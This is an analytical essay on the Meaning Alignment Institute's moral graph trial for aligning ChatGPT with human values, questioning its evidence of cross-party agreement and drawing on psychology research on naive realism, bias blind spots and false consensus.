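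These sums assume that each party supplied half the voters on every arrow, which is unlikely. Edelman said the team could show an arrow only to people who could relate to the value in some way. A story that began with Religious Adherence would mostly have gone to people whose own cards were religious, and those people lean Republican in the United States. A secular Democrat would have been more likely to get stories about weighing options or thinking for oneself. Although the sample as a whole was representative, the voters on a given arrow probably weren't, so many arrows may record agreement among people who already had similar concerns.

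Pooling all 1,500 votes would give much more precise answers about the parties in general. For example, one could estimate how much less often Republicans approve of moves away from cards that mostly Republicans wrote. With several hundred votes from each party, even a modest gap would be detectable. This requires only the votes and the participants' affiliations.

### Whether the cards were partisan

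A Republican's endorsement of a card is surprising only if Republicans tend to resist that card, and the interview made such cards rare by looking for the values behind rules and slogans. The institute explains that a participant who says "Talk to the local religious leader" has given a rule, and that the value behind it may be that the girl should have wise mentors in her life. A participant who offers the slogan "Her body, her choice" may care that people have to live with the decisions they make. In the podcast, Edelman reworked a similar slogan into the idea that people grow by wrestling with their own decisions, and said this version isn't divisive at all.

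Few Republicans would object to people wrestling with their decisions, and few Democrats would object to wise mentors. Greenberg remarked that the rewording removes the conclusion from the value, so a card describes how to think about an abortion but leaves open whether to have one. Edelman agreed and called this important.

This rewording suits the institute's purposes, because a chatbot has to say something to the girl, and a card that both parties can accept is more useful than two slogans. Edelman thinks the chatbot did a good job of putting contentious ideas in a more relatable way. But the rewording also makes the votes weaker evidence that people rose above their party. A Democrat who approves of a card about mentors may be approving of something Democrats have always liked, now separated from the conservative policy that once came with it.

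Participants were asked what ChatGPT should take into account in its reply, and people can agree on that while disagreeing about abortion itself. Before the trial, the institute wrote that its process should filter out disputes over who wins and who loses rather than decide them. It expected any factional voting that got past the filters to appear as cycles, in which arrows lead from one card through others and back to the start. The trial produced one small cycle, and the researchers ignored its arrows when they combined the votes. Because the process removes much of the conflict before anyone votes, the lack of conflict among the votes is a weaker finding than it would be in an ordinary survey.

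Klingefjord and colleagues also mention no label showing the party of a card's author, so a Republican who approved of a card that began with a Democrat would not have known it. Without labels, party loyalty couldn't directly influence the vote, which probably helped people judge the cards on their content. But it also means the trial didn't test whether people can give credit to a value they know comes from the other side, which many people would find harder.

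Greenberg suggested a simpler reason for the agreement, that people may recognise the worth of values that play little part in their own lives. Someone who doesn't care much about honesty, for example, can still see why others do. Edelman accepted this as part of the explanation and added that people who have never been doctors or parents haven't needed the values of those roles, but can often see their point when asked to imagine being in that position. If so, a yes may mean only that the voter can see what is good about the new card. The definition of "wiser" also requires that she could do without the old one.

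### Choosing cards from other questions

One comparison in the trial might show how carefully people were choosing. On the six-card screen, the researchers mixed cards that participants had produced for the same question with cards from the other two. A person who had picked the abortion question might see a card from an interview about homework. Participants chose 38.2% of the cards from their own question and 38.3% of the cards from the others.

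Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards generalise. They argue that if a value made sense only for the question that produced it, people would have picked only cards from their own question. A card about helping someone think critically could well be as useful to a frightened girl as to someone reading news about the riot.

Participants may instead have picked cards that sounded wise and paid little attention to the question. Nearly every card describes something admirable, and after an eight-minute interview a participant may not check whether each one fits. This reading fits poorly with the paper's claim that values depend heavily on context. At least some cards would presumably be good advice about homework but poor advice about abortion, so some gap between the two rates would have been reassuring.

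If all 500 participants saw six cards, they made about 3,000 choices, so a true difference between Republicans and Democrats of more than about four percentage points would probably have appeared in the results. Participants also rejected more than 60% of the cards, so they weren't approving cards indiscriminately.

The way the software chose the cards probably explains some of the result. It showed people the cards closest to their own, so a card from another question appeared only if it already resembled what the participant had said. A card about ritalin or rioters would seldom have reached someone worried about the girl's conscience. The test therefore shows that similar-sounding cards did equally well wherever they came from, but not that a typical card would do as well on another question. Including a few unrelated cards would have tested whether people were considering the question.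 If they had chosen Religious Adherence as often for the question about the rioters' weapons as for the one about abortion, it would be hard to believe that they were.

Participants who tick appealing cards without considering the question may also approve of appealing stories without considering what the narrator gave up.

### The rise of "Informed Autonomy"

Klingefjord and colleagues also wanted to know whether the graph would find expertise without anyone naming the experts. For the abortion question, they treated experience as a stand-in for expertise. Using a language model, they found 60 interviews in which participants said they had had an abortion or considered one. These interviews led to 20 different cards. The most common, "Informed Autonomy", came from 22% of the interviews, or about 13.

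As votes came in, the card rose towards the top when ranked by PageRank but slipped slightly when ranked by the number of direct votes. The researchers conclude that ranking cards with the graph can reveal the wisdom of people with relevant experience when simply counting votes would not.

The difference arises because PageRank also counts indirect support. The institute justifies this by assuming that someone who ranks another person's value above her own also trusts that person's judgment about what is wiser still. It also assumes that "wiser" is transitive, so if B is wiser than A and C is wiser than B, then C is wiser than A. Klingefjord and colleagues say this assumption seems to hold for at least one step but needs more research.

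A high rank for Informed Autonomy is weak evidence of how Republicans judged it, because PageRank also counts indirect support. The card sounds closer to the pro-choice side than most, so Republican votes for it would be some of the most interesting in the trial. But if Republicans approved of the move from Religious Adherence to Faith-anchored personal growth, and Democrats approved of the move from there to Informed Autonomy, PageRank would pass some of the Republicans' support on to Informed Autonomy, even if every one of those Republicans would have rejected it in a direct comparison.

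The claim about expertise is also weaker than the rising line makes it look. About 47 of the 60 conversations led to a card other than the one Klingefjord and colleagues tracked. If experience of the decision makes someone an expert, the experts disagreed, and the tracked value was the most popular among them. A model looking for people who had considered an abortion may well have counted the participant behind Religious Adherence, because of what she recalled from college. Her experience was as relevant as anybody's, but other participants ranked her card below Faith-anchored personal growth. Showing that the graph rewards experience would require comparing the ranks of all 20 cards with those of cards from people who had never faced the choice.

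### Limits and later work

Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They tested only Americans, and they say it remains to be seen whether the process would find the same convergence in countries such as Nigeria, China or the United Arab Emirates. They asked participants which values they would use themselves in answering the girl, but the values were meant to guide a language model, and the best values for a human therapist may not be the best for a machine in that role. They also expect some questions to be about power, with no value that balances the two sides. For those, they suggest separate models for different groups or an ordinary vote.

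According to the 2023 report, participants were judging a process and had never used a chatbot trained on the graph. The institute expected satisfaction to fall once the graph had consequences that some people disliked. Agreement on the stories could fall too. A Republican who approved of a card in the abstract might change her mind after reading the answer it produces for a girl who wants an abortion.

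Each participant judged the stories in one short session. OpenAI reports that many of the ten teams found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from day to day. Having some participants judge the same stories again a week later would have shown how stable their judgments were.

One of the paper's authors presented it on the forum LessWrong, in *New paper on aligning AI with human values*. A reader who admired the work said their biggest question was whether the team had collected data on how the results change when the process is varied in sensible ways. The paper compares the process with Pol.is, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements, but not with other versions of the process itself. The reader also hoped that later projects would try to tackle moral conflict.

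In its 2023 report, the Meaning Alignment Institute proposed a larger graph built from 100 questions instead of three, with participants from around the world, at a cost of about $50,000. The 2024 paper mentions a larger graph and a model in training. Klingefjord's *Wise AI*, a funding proposal for the next stage, describes a project of four to six months that would generate synthetic data from the same theory of moral learning, train an open model on it, and have paid workers evaluate the result. His closing note says that the money had come from other sources and refers readers to the institute's newsletter, but it contains no results. *Research Applications*, the institute's list of current projects, lists the larger graph as a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" that is funded and in progress.

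A synthetic graph could be useful for training, but it can't show whether Republicans and Democrats agree, because a model would generate the data that people supplied in the trial. The Meaning Alignment Institute's code for this later work, described in its *Wise AI*, compares two ways of responding to a moral situation and automatically scores which is wiser. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2023 trial with new participants, so the evidence on how the two parties judge these transitions still comes from one run with 500 people.

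## What participants said about values ranked above theirs

In a follow-up survey, Klingefjord and colleagues found that 89.1% of participants felt well represented, 70.3% agreed that they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% had gained respect for the other participants. They also report that 89% accepted their own value's position in the graph. If those people meant that another value was wiser than theirs, this would be the trial's most direct evidence on whether people endorse other values over their own. But the paper describes this survey question in two ways, and only one supports that reading.

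### Representation, learning and respect

Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 4 or 5 as agreement. The researchers don't say how many people answered each question. The number can't have been exactly 500 every time, because any share of 500 people is a multiple of 0.2%, and 70.3% and 89.1% are not. If it was close to 500, the margins of error are only three or four percentage points.

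The paper's text quotes one survey question in full: "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care about?" The question covers both the participant's own card and the cards she supported afterwards. A father who wrote "Inspiring Discipline", voted for "Igniting Curiosity" and then gave this question a 5 may already have cared about curiosity, in which case his vote was a form of agreement. Or he may have started to care about it only when he read the card, and he could still have answered 5.

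The answers do count against weak attachment to the cards as an explanation for the votes, since most participants felt well represented.

People can learn about others' values without coming to think them wise. A Democrat could learn that many Americans want a chatbot to send people back to scripture without liking the idea any better. Klingefjord and colleagues cite the 70.3% to support their comparison of the transition stories to public deliberation. But participants had also just read six cards based on other people's interviews, and they may have learned more from those than from the stories.

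The figure for respect has a similar problem. The Meaning Alignment Institute summarises it as respect for "those across the political divide", but the question it describes was whether people gained respect for other participants when they saw their values. Participants saw GPT-4's wording of those values, so a Democrat who respected the participant behind "Religious Adherence" would not have seen that person's opening answer, which told the girl she would be committing murder.

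The text of the 2023 report describes the differences between the parties without giving numbers. Republicans endorsed the values they had submitted and voted for even more strongly than Democrats, and were more likely to say that the process had clarified their thinking. They also trusted it more to create a wise version of ChatGPT. Democrats gained more respect for other participants. Both groups thought their own contributions would probably make it into the wiser ChatGPT. With at most about 250 people in each party, a gap of less than roughly eight points on the respect question could easily be due to chance.

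Republicans were more satisfied than Democrats, which makes it less likely that conservatives felt GPT-4 was steering them away from their views. The gap in respect is harder to interpret because the survey asked people how much respect they had gained, but not how much they had at the start. Democrats may have started with less.

### Two accounts of the 89% figure

In the paper's main text, the researchers say they showed participants their own value next to two neighbours in the final graph, one voted wiser by other people and one voted less wise. When asked, 89% agreed that their value had ended up in a fair position.

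The researchers give a different account in an appendix, where they say they asked people who had articulated a "less wise value" whether they endorsed the winning "wiser value" ahead of their own, and that in 89% of cases they did. The appendix refers readers to the main text for this result, so both passages almost certainly describe the same answers.

People can accept a result as fair without thinking the winner deserved to win. A losing candidate may agree that officials counted the votes properly and still believe she would have governed better. In the same way, the father could see that most people prefer curiosity, have no complaint about how they voted, and still think discipline is wiser.

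Many more participants could call their value's position fair than think the value just above it is wiser. Suppose 50 out of 100 participants think the value just above theirs is wiser, and all 50 call the position fair. If 39 of the other 50 also call it fair, because they accept the majority's verdict or don't much mind, the result is 89%, even though only half think another value is wiser than their own.

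The opposite mismatch is also possible. A mother might agree that the value above hers is wiser but call her value's position unfair, because she thinks the value below hers is just as good as her own.

The two accounts also differ about who answered, with the main text referring to participants in general and the appendix only to those whose value lost. This difference matters less, because if a fifth of participants held winning values and all of them called the position fair, the share among the rest would still be 69 out of 80, or 86%.

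It matters more which value people were comparing with their own. A neighbouring value is one arrow away from theirs, while the winning value may be several arrows away. Someone who wanted ChatGPT to give the girl a bulleted list of viewpoints might agree that helping her find a mentor is wiser, but still reject the value at the end of the chain, helping her think critically about the viewpoints.

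The main text is probably more accurate, because it describes what participants saw, while the appendix mentions the result in passing. The abstract has a third version, in which 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their value wasn't voted the wisest. That is closer to the main text, but it describes a judgment about the whole graph rather than about one card's place in it. The researchers don't print the question, and the 2023 report's discussion of the survey leaves it out. The institute released data on participants' experience, which might show which version is right.

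Klingefjord and colleagues hope that people could check a more capable AI's moral reasoning. They support this partly by saying that participants "retroactively endorsed" values that others considered wiser than theirs. The claim helps only if participants answered the appendix's version of the question. If they were only accepting the outcome of a vote, some of them will have deferred to the majority without checking the reasoning behind its conclusion.

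Even the appendix's version would leave some doubt, because participants knew how others had voted when they answered. A person may reasonably change her mind because a majority disagrees with her, but her answer then adds little to the majority's votes. The researchers could have measured this influence by showing some participants a randomly chosen card, telling them that others had voted it wiser, and asking the same question. If 80% had found that fair too, the 89% would be weak evidence that people agreed with the graph.

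On Clearer Thinking, Edelman said that after the interview, the software showed participants other people's values and asked whether each was wiser or less wise than their own. He said "many" found one they considered wiser. These answers would be better evidence than the 89%, since people would have given them without first hearing the majority's verdict. But he gave no number, and the paper's account of the same screen doesn't include this comparison.

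*Beyond Preferences* (2026) reports a later survey that asked about two similar judgments separately. It recruited 101 people to evaluate constitutions, which are lists of principles for an AI system to follow. Fifty of them each saw six principles and said whether they personally agreed with each one, then whether it would be appropriate for governing AI for the US public. The moral graph survey needed a similar pair of questions, one about whether the ranking was fair and one about whether the higher value was wiser.

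### How ideological the first answers were

Klingefjord and colleagues worried that strongly ideological participants would see the process as a dishonest attempt to convert them to another cause. To check, they had a language model rate how ideological each participant's opening answer was, from 1 to 5. The prompt told the model to look for answers that echoed political slogans and ignored the specifics of the question, passed strong judgment on other people's lives, or aimed to persuade the reader. The researchers grouped the answers as not ideological, slightly ideological or very ideological, and compared each group's average response to the question about whether their values expressed what they cared about. They found no correlation between how ideological the answers were and these responses.

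People who began with slogans felt as well represented as everyone else, which is a good result for the chatbot. But nearly nine in ten participants felt well represented, which left little room for one group to score lower than another, so the result is less informative than it might look. The size of the very ideological group also matters, and the text of the paper doesn't give it.

The ratings apply to a single message, so they may miss a good deal about its writer. A committed partisan who opened with "she should talk to someone she trusts" would be rated not ideological, while someone with no fixed politics could be rated highly ideological for writing an angry sentence about the rioters.

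Most importantly, the comparison covers how people felt about the values they had submitted and voted for, not whether ideological participants were less willing to rank another value above their own, where ideology would probably matter most. The appendix says that users overwhelmingly believed the winning values deserved their place, "including ideological ones", but gives no separate figure for them. The researchers had the data to produce one by splitting the fairness answers and, better still, the votes on transitions by the same three groups.

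### The comparison with Polis

The researchers ran two other processes for comparison, which makes the survey figures easier to judge. Each used the voting platform Polis and had 300 participants representative of the US.

The first run repeated the public consultation behind *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), in which members of the public helped choose a chatbot's rules. Participants in the original voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on at least 40 rules and could add their own. The new run asked the same question and started from the first 25 rules of the original. The second run asked how ChatGPT should answer the Christian girl, and started from 25 opening answers that people had typed to the moral graph chatbot.

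The moral graph process scored higher on every question the researchers considered relevant, including whether people trusted the process and whether they thought their contributions would end up in the right place. The samples were similar, so the difference is hard to attribute to the kind of people who sign up for paid studies.

Other differences between the processes might have affected participants' answers. Participants in the moral graph trial chose their topic and had a chatbot interview them about their own lives, while the Polis participants mostly clicked on other people's sentences. On abortion, the Polis participants started from raw opening answers, while the moral graph participants read values that GPT-4 had already made more relatable. Some of the questions also suit Polis badly. People could finish the original consultation without adding a rule, and those who submitted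 nothing have little basis for judging whether their submission reached the right place.

The comparison is therefore evidence about satisfaction, but not directly about wisdom, because nobody compared the top-ranked values with the statements that won on Polis. The researchers could have shown both sets to new people, without saying which process had produced them, and asked which would lead to better advice for the girl. The comparison also doesn't help with the 89% figure, because the researchers asked only the moral graph participants, who had a graph to look at, the fairness question.

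### Answers given after a pleasant task

Participants answered most of the survey right after a short session, much of which they spent with a chatbot that thanked them for their thoughts and asked to hear more. Those answers are a fair guide to how the session felt, and they could have revealed serious failures, such as a chatbot that talked down to conservatives or wrote cards that people didn't recognise.

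Participants often seem to feel good after such sessions. OpenAI reports that many of the ten teams it funded found participants more hopeful afterwards about the public's ability to help guide AI, although the teams' methods differed widely. So a positive response doesn't show that people judged values on their merits.

The wording of a question can add to the effect. The Collective Dialogues team, which wrote policies for AI assistants with public input, also asked about trust at the end of a session. According to *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), the organisers first explained that they had built the draft policy from points of consensus and would revise it to make it more representative. They then asked whether participants would trust the process to produce a policy that reflected informed public consensus, a question their explanation had nearly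 answered. The Meaning Alignment Institute asked whether people would trust its process to create a wise version of ChatGPT, though none of them had used such a version.

The researchers may have asked the fairness question later than the others, because it relied on the final graph, which didn't exist when the first participants finished. They would have had to go back to those people, and anyone who had disliked the trial would have been less likely to respond. The paper doesn't report how many responded.

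The five comments the institute quotes, all from people who enjoyed the trial, are also about the experience. One person called reflecting on their own values "a most rewarding experience", another was "honored" to take part, and a third was happy to help improve ChatGPT. None of the five people mentions another person's value or says that reading one changed their mind.

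## Experiments on how people see their own judgment and other people's

People who say they judged a rival's value fairly may sincerely believe it. Since the 1970s, psychologists have compared what people think about their own judgment with how they actually judge. Lee Ross of Stanford University and his collaborators did much of this research. Their experiments didn't use values cards, so applying the findings to the moral graph takes some inference.

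### Opponents seem further away than they are

Ross and Andrew Ward described naive realism in 1996 as three linked beliefs. People think they see the world objectively. They expect anyone who thinks sensibly about the same information to reach the same conclusions. When someone disagrees, they infer that this person lacks information, reasons badly, or is biased by ideology or self-interest.

Someone who thinks like this about the other party can explain its values without assuming they are wise. A Democrat may believe Republicans want the Christian girl to talk to a mentor because their church tells them to, and a Republican may believe Democrats want her to choose for herself because that is the party line.

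Robinson, Keltner and colleagues (1995), in *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal*, tested how accurate such pictures of opponents are. In 1986 a car killed Michael Griffith, a young Black man, as he ran from a group of white pursuers in Howard Beach, New York. The researchers gave the same one-page summary of the case to 23 liberal, 20 conservative and 16 politically neutral Stanford students, who rated the truth of statements that reflected badly on either the pursuers or Griffith. On a scale from 0 to 100, with higher scores less favourable to the pursuers, the liberals averaged 63 and the conservatives 54.

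The students also guessed how the average liberal and the average conservative would score. Liberals and conservatives both expected a gap of about 36 points, four times the real one, and the neutral students expected 41. Most of the error was in the guesses about conservatives. The students predicted that the average conservative would interpret the case more favourably to the pursuers than any of the 20 conservatives actually did. Conservatives made the same mistake about their own side.

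In a companion study on abortion, 27 pro-choice and 25 pro-life members of campus groups read six stories about women deciding to have an abortion. The pro-life students felt less sympathy for the women, by about 2 points on the researchers' scale, but both groups overestimated the gap. The pro-choice students expected 3.3 points and the pro-life students 3.7. In a follow-up survey, however, both sides underestimated how many strongly pro-choice students thought that restricting abortion would lead to more deaths from illegal abortions. They had guessed 80 to 90%, but every strongly pro-choice student thought so.

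Robinson and colleagues also asked what had shaped people's views on abortion. On a seven-point scale, the pro-life students rated the influence of general political orientation at 2.2 for their own views, 4.4 for a typical pro-life student's and 5.1 for a typical pro-choice student's. The pro-choice students showed the same pattern less strongly. Students on both sides therefore tended to see their own views as less influenced by politics than those of their allies.

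People may judge an ally more kindly when they can read the ally's opinions. Nautilus' *Are You a Naive Realist?* describes another of Ross's experiments, in which students read questionnaires that their peers had filled in. The students thought that the peers who agreed with them had relied on reason, and attributed the other peers' views to sources of error.

The 1995 samples were small and came from one liberal university. Robinson and colleagues also acknowledge that some students may have described an extreme conservative when asked for an average one. Sherman, Nelson and Ross (2003) applied the idea to the dispute over affirmative action, where they expected the two sides to have more common ground than either realised. Some caution about single experiments is also reasonable. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that researchers repeated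 274 published findings and got a significant result in the original direction for only 55%.

If the finding holds, it affects people who read about the moral graph as well as those who voted in it. Readers who greatly overestimate how hostile Republicans are to a card about conscience will be too impressed when Republicans approve of it. If the Republicans were closer to the card all along, their approval is weaker evidence, just as the father's yes would mean less if he had only half-believed in discipline.

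### When people know whose idea it is

Naive realism also predicts reactive devaluation, in which people think less of an idea once they learn that an opponent proposed it. In a street survey in the 1980s, researchers showed pedestrians a nuclear disarmament proposal. Of those who believed it came from President Reagan, 90% supported it, compared with 44% of those who believed it came from the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

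Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, found the same reaction among people living with the conflict. Israeli Jews judged a real Israeli peace plan less favourably when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians rather than to the Israeli government. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought the other side had written it. Arabs and Jewish "hawks" also saw a proposal from a dovish Israeli government as relatively bad for their own people, but Jewish "doves" didn't, so the devaluation depends partly on which government people regard as an opponent.

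This reaction can be sensible. *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010), a study of Israeli attitudes to a two-state solution, points out that people who are unsure what a proposal is worth can reasonably consider who supports it. An enemy's enthusiasm may mean that the terms favour the enemy. The argument is weaker when Republicans and Democrats judge advice to a frightened girl, because they are not dividing up a territory. But a Democrat who learns that a Republican wrote a card about mentors can better guess what the author meant by "mentor".

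Bonomi (2026), in *Disagreement Spillovers*, separates the speaker from the argument more carefully, using survey experiments with about 6,500 American adults. In the main experiment, people first gave their own view on abortion. Some then read a message recommending that the United States join a Pacific trade agreement, or stay out of it. Others read a message in which the speaker also took a pro-life or pro-choice position.

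People who disagreed with the speaker about abortion were much less persuaded about trade. When the speaker argued for joining the agreement, these readers' support was 13 percentage points lower than among people who had read only the argument, and 11 points lower than among people who had read no message. When the speaker argued against joining, their support was 20 points higher than among people who had read only that argument. Sharing the reader's view on abortion made a speaker almost no more persuasive.

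A follow-up described every speaker as belonging to no party. Among pro-choice readers, support for the agreement still fell by 11 points when the speaker who recommended joining was also pro-life. When Bonomi attributed the same two passages to different speakers, the effect disappeared. So the readers had turned against a particular speaker, rather than simply reacting to a party label or to the mention of abortion.

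Bonomi asks whether this could be ordinary caution about whom to trust. In the simplest model, people who don't know a speaker's position on abortion give the advice a weight somewhere between what they would give an ally's and an opponent's:

p(U) = λp(A) + (1 − λ)p(M)

Here p is a reader's belief that the policy is good for her after an unknown speaker (U), a moral ally (A) or a moral opponent (M) recommends it, and λ is the probability she gave to the unknown speaker being an ally. If learning that the speaker is an opponent lowers her belief, learning that the speaker is an ally must raise it. Bonomi found that belief fell when the speaker was an opponent but did not clearly rise when the speaker was an ally, and suggests that moral disagreement makes people distance themselves from positions they associate with the other group.

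The model could still hold if readers assume that almost any stranger agrees with them, because learning that one does would then change their beliefs little. The rise should be (1 − λ)/λ times the fall. If readers put λ at 0.7 and their support moves in proportion to their beliefs, the falls of 13 and 20 points should come with gains in persuasion of about 5.5 and 8.7 points. Bonomi estimated gains of 2.4 and 0.6 points, with standard errors of 2.3 and 3.3. Trust could therefore explain much of the result for the message in favour of joining, but it is a poor fit for the result for the message against joining.

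These experiments suggest that few people would endorse a rival's value if they knew where it came from. The 2023 votes don't test this, since the trial apparently put no party labels on its cards. Participants could sometimes have guessed a card's party, because "Religious Adherence" sounds like a Republican's card, but the chatbot's rewording removed most such clues.

The parties may therefore be quite hostile to each other despite the high agreement in the trial. That agreement is still useful for deciding what a chatbot should say, since the girl asking for advice won't see a party label either.

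A researcher could test the prediction by showing everyone the same cards and story, and telling a random half that a Republican wrote the new card and the other half that a Democrat did. If 80% of Democrats approve when told a Democrat wrote it, and the Republican label lowers this by 13 points, the study would need about 180 Democrats in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

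### Why people's own sense of being fair is weak evidence

People tend to notice bias in others more readily than in themselves. This bias blind spot affects what a rater can report about her own vote. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, described several biases to Stanford students, who consistently rated themselves as less susceptible than the average student.

In a follow-up, students compared themselves with their peers on personal qualities such as how considerate they were, and most rated themselves above average. The researchers then told them that 70 to 80% of people overrate themselves in this kind of comparison. Even so, 63% said their ratings had been objective, and another 13% thought they had been too modest. If the 70% figure held for these students, at least 46% of them had overrated themselves and still denied it.

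In 2007, Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler argued that the blind spot arises because people use different evidence to judge themselves and others. We judge other people's bias from what they do, but we look inward for a biased motive when we judge our own. Bias mostly works without our noticing, so we find no such motive and conclude that we were fair. In one experiment, Pronin and Kugler recorded people thinking aloud about whether bias had affected an answer they had given. The speakers convinced themselves that it probably hadn't, but observers who heard the recordings weren't persuaded.

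A participant in the moral graph trial could go through the same process. She might read a story about someone who came to value mentors, ask herself whether party loyalty is influencing her answer, and find no sign that it is. She would sincerely report that she had set politics aside, and she would probably have said the same if politics had decided her vote.

In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot*, West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) asked people how prone they and others were to well-known errors of reasoning, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. People thought others were more prone to most of these errors than they were themselves. The gap was no smaller among people with higher cognitive ability or more reflective thinkers, and if anything it was slightly larger among those with higher ability. People without a blind spot were also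 no better at avoiding the errors. Recruiting more intelligent participants would therefore not make their claims to fairness more reliable.

Scopelliti and colleagues (2015), in *Bias Blind Spot*, built a questionnaire to measure how strongly people see themselves as less biased than others. In a sample of more than 600 Americans, over 85% thought they were less biased than the average American, and only one person said they were more biased.

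That figure doesn't by itself show that most of them were wrong, because a small, extremely biased minority can raise the average enough that most people really are below it. Scopelliti and colleagues have a better argument. They found that the size of a person's blind spot was unrelated to how well she made decisions, so better reasoning doesn't explain why some people claimed to be unusually unbiased. People with larger blind spots were also more likely to ignore other people's advice, so in a moral graph they might be slow to see a stranger's card as wiser than their own.

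Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the original work in 2021 and found the blind spot again, so the effect looks solid. It shows that asking raters whether they were impartial is nearly useless, but it doesn't show that any particular vote was partial, because impartial people also say that they are impartial. If 90% of impartial raters and 85% of partial ones would say they had judged fairly, the likelihood ratio of such a statement would be about 1.06, and it would raise the probability that a rater was impartial from 0.5 to only 0.51.

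### How common people think their own views are

Naive realism concerns people who disagree, while the false consensus effect concerns how many people we expect to agree with us. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, gave 320 Stanford students one of four short stories that ended in a choice. In one, a man outside a supermarket asks whether you like shopping there, and you say yes. He then says a crew has filmed you and asks you to let the supermarket use the film in a commercial. Students who would agree thought that 76% of their peers would too, while those who would refuse thought that 57% would agree. The gap was in the same direction in all four stories and averaged about 17 points.

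The students also rated the personality of a typical person who would make each choice. Those who would sign the release drew stronger conclusions about people who refused than about people who signed, and those who would refuse did the reverse. Each group saw its own choice as ordinary and the opposite choice as a sign of unusual character.

In the best-known version, Ross and colleagues actually asked students to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's". Those who agreed estimated that 62% of other students would also agree, and those who refused estimated that 67% would refuse. Both groups believed they were in the majority, so at least one group was wrong.

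The effect held up better than most of the findings retested in *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018). The project repeated 28 published findings with large samples from many countries, and only 15, including the one based on the supermarket story, produced a significant effect in the original direction. Among 7,205 participants, those who would sign expected 69% of others to sign, and those who would refuse expected 43%. For a second story, about whether to contest a speeding ticket, the corresponding figures were 72% and 49% among 7,827 people. Only seven of the 28 replications, including both of these, found a larger effect than the original study.

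Even a perfect replication can't show that anyone reasoned badly. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that a person's own choice is evidence about other people, and that a sensible person would use it. If you draw one chip from an urn of unknown contents and it is blue, you should expect more blue chips in the urn than someone who hasn't drawn any would.

If every proportion of blue chips is equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives a best estimate of (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k blue chips in n draws. After one draw, this is 2/3 if the chip was blue and 1/3 if it wasn't. So the estimates of two students who know nothing about their peers except their own choice could differ by 33 points without either student making a mistake. The 17-point gap in the 1977 study looks modest by comparison.

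But students know something about their peers, and that information should shrink the gap. If two people have seen the same 20 draws, plus one more each that came out differently, their estimates should differ by only 1/23, or about 4 percentage points. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, used this point to separate reasonable projection from excessive projection.

Krueger and Clement start by agreeing with Dawes that assuming others share your tastes is usually a good bet, because most people's tastes roughly match the majority's. Suppose 70% of people like each of two film actors, and 30% like each of two others. Someone who likes both popular actors and one of the unpopular ones can't tell which of her tastes is unusual. Guessing that 60% of people like each of her three favourites would be moderate projection, but guessing 80% would overestimate the popularity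 of all three. Krueger and Clement therefore tested whether people's errors, and not just their estimates, lean towards their own answers.

In one experiment, 122 students at Brown University said whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality test, then estimated what percentage of people would agree with each. For every statement, those who agreed gave a higher estimate on average than those who disagreed. The students' estimates correlated with their own answers at 0.35, and the errors in those estimates correlated with their answers at 0.16, so projecting their own answers onto other people was only partly justified.

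Information did little to remove overprojection. The researchers warned some students about the bias and asked them to be accurate, showed others the true percentage after each estimate, and did both for another group. Between 70% and 90% of the students in these groups still overprojected, compared with 67% of those who had no help. In a later experiment, people kept favouring their own answer after learning that 20 randomly chosen others had all answered the same way. People give their own case more weight than the evidence supports, although Dawes was right that projecting from oneself isn't a fallacy.

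People exaggerate both how many others agree with them and how far away their opponents are. The two tendencies can coexist because they concern different groups. In an earlier study by Krueger and a colleague, people overprojected onto the general population and onto their own sex but not onto the opposite sex. Van Boven, Judd and Sherman (2012) designed their measurements to detect both projection and exaggerated polarisation in the same person. A Democrat can overestimate how many Americans share her view on abortion and also imagine that the Republicans who disagree with her are more extreme than they are.

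### Reading one's own value into someone else's card

A values card is a short text by an unnamed author. If people assume by default that others are like them, a rater may assume that the author meant what she would have meant by the same words. She then approves of her own value in someone else's wording, but her rating is recorded as favoring another value over her own.

One criterion that Klingefjord and colleagues drew from participants is helping the person find wiser people with more life experience who can give her perspective. A conservative may imagine a pastor, while a liberal may imagine an older friend who had an abortion. The psychologist Solomon Asch pointed out that people who seem to disagree may be judging different things, and the same can be true of people who seem to agree.

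The false consensus experiments measured people's estimates of how common a view is, so they support this account only indirectly. *Differential Construal and the False Consensus Effect* (Gilovich, 1990) provides more direct support. Gilovich found that the effect was larger for questions that left more room for interpretation, which suggests that people interpret a question in their own way and then assume that others interpret it the same way.

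Klingefjord and colleagues criticise statements that bridge differences by being "nebulous, ambiguous, or vapid". They want values specific enough that sharing one means something, so they list what a person pays attention to. This surely helps, but such a list can still leave open whose advice counts as wise, and political disputes about abortion are often about that question.

Party labels would change how raters read the cards, but wouldn't necessarily make their votes more impartial. Without a label, a rater can assume the author is like her and overestimate how much they agree, while a rival party's label may instead lead her to discount the author's view and underestimate their agreement. A study with both labeled and unlabeled cards would show how much the two effects change the votes, though neither kind of card would produce votes free of both.

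### One Democrat's yes

Suppose a Democrat's own card is about letting people make their own choices. She reads a story about someone who gave up that value for the value of finding wise mentors, and she answers that the person became wiser. The card about mentors came from an interview with a Republican.

If naive realism is at work, her answer depended on her not knowing who wrote the card. Suppose 60% of Democrats like her say yes without a label, and a Republican label would lower this by the 13 points found in Bonomi's trade experiment. Then about one in five of those who said yes would have said no if they had seen the label. Her yes may still be good evidence about the mentors card, because she judged it on its wording, but it is weak evidence of whether she would recognise wisdom in a Republican.

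Because of the bias blind spot, asking her whether she was fair wouldn't settle much. She would look for party loyalty in her thinking, find none and say so, whether or not it had influenced her. Her own testimony is therefore no reason to trust her yes, though the blind spot doesn't make that yes any less likely to be right.

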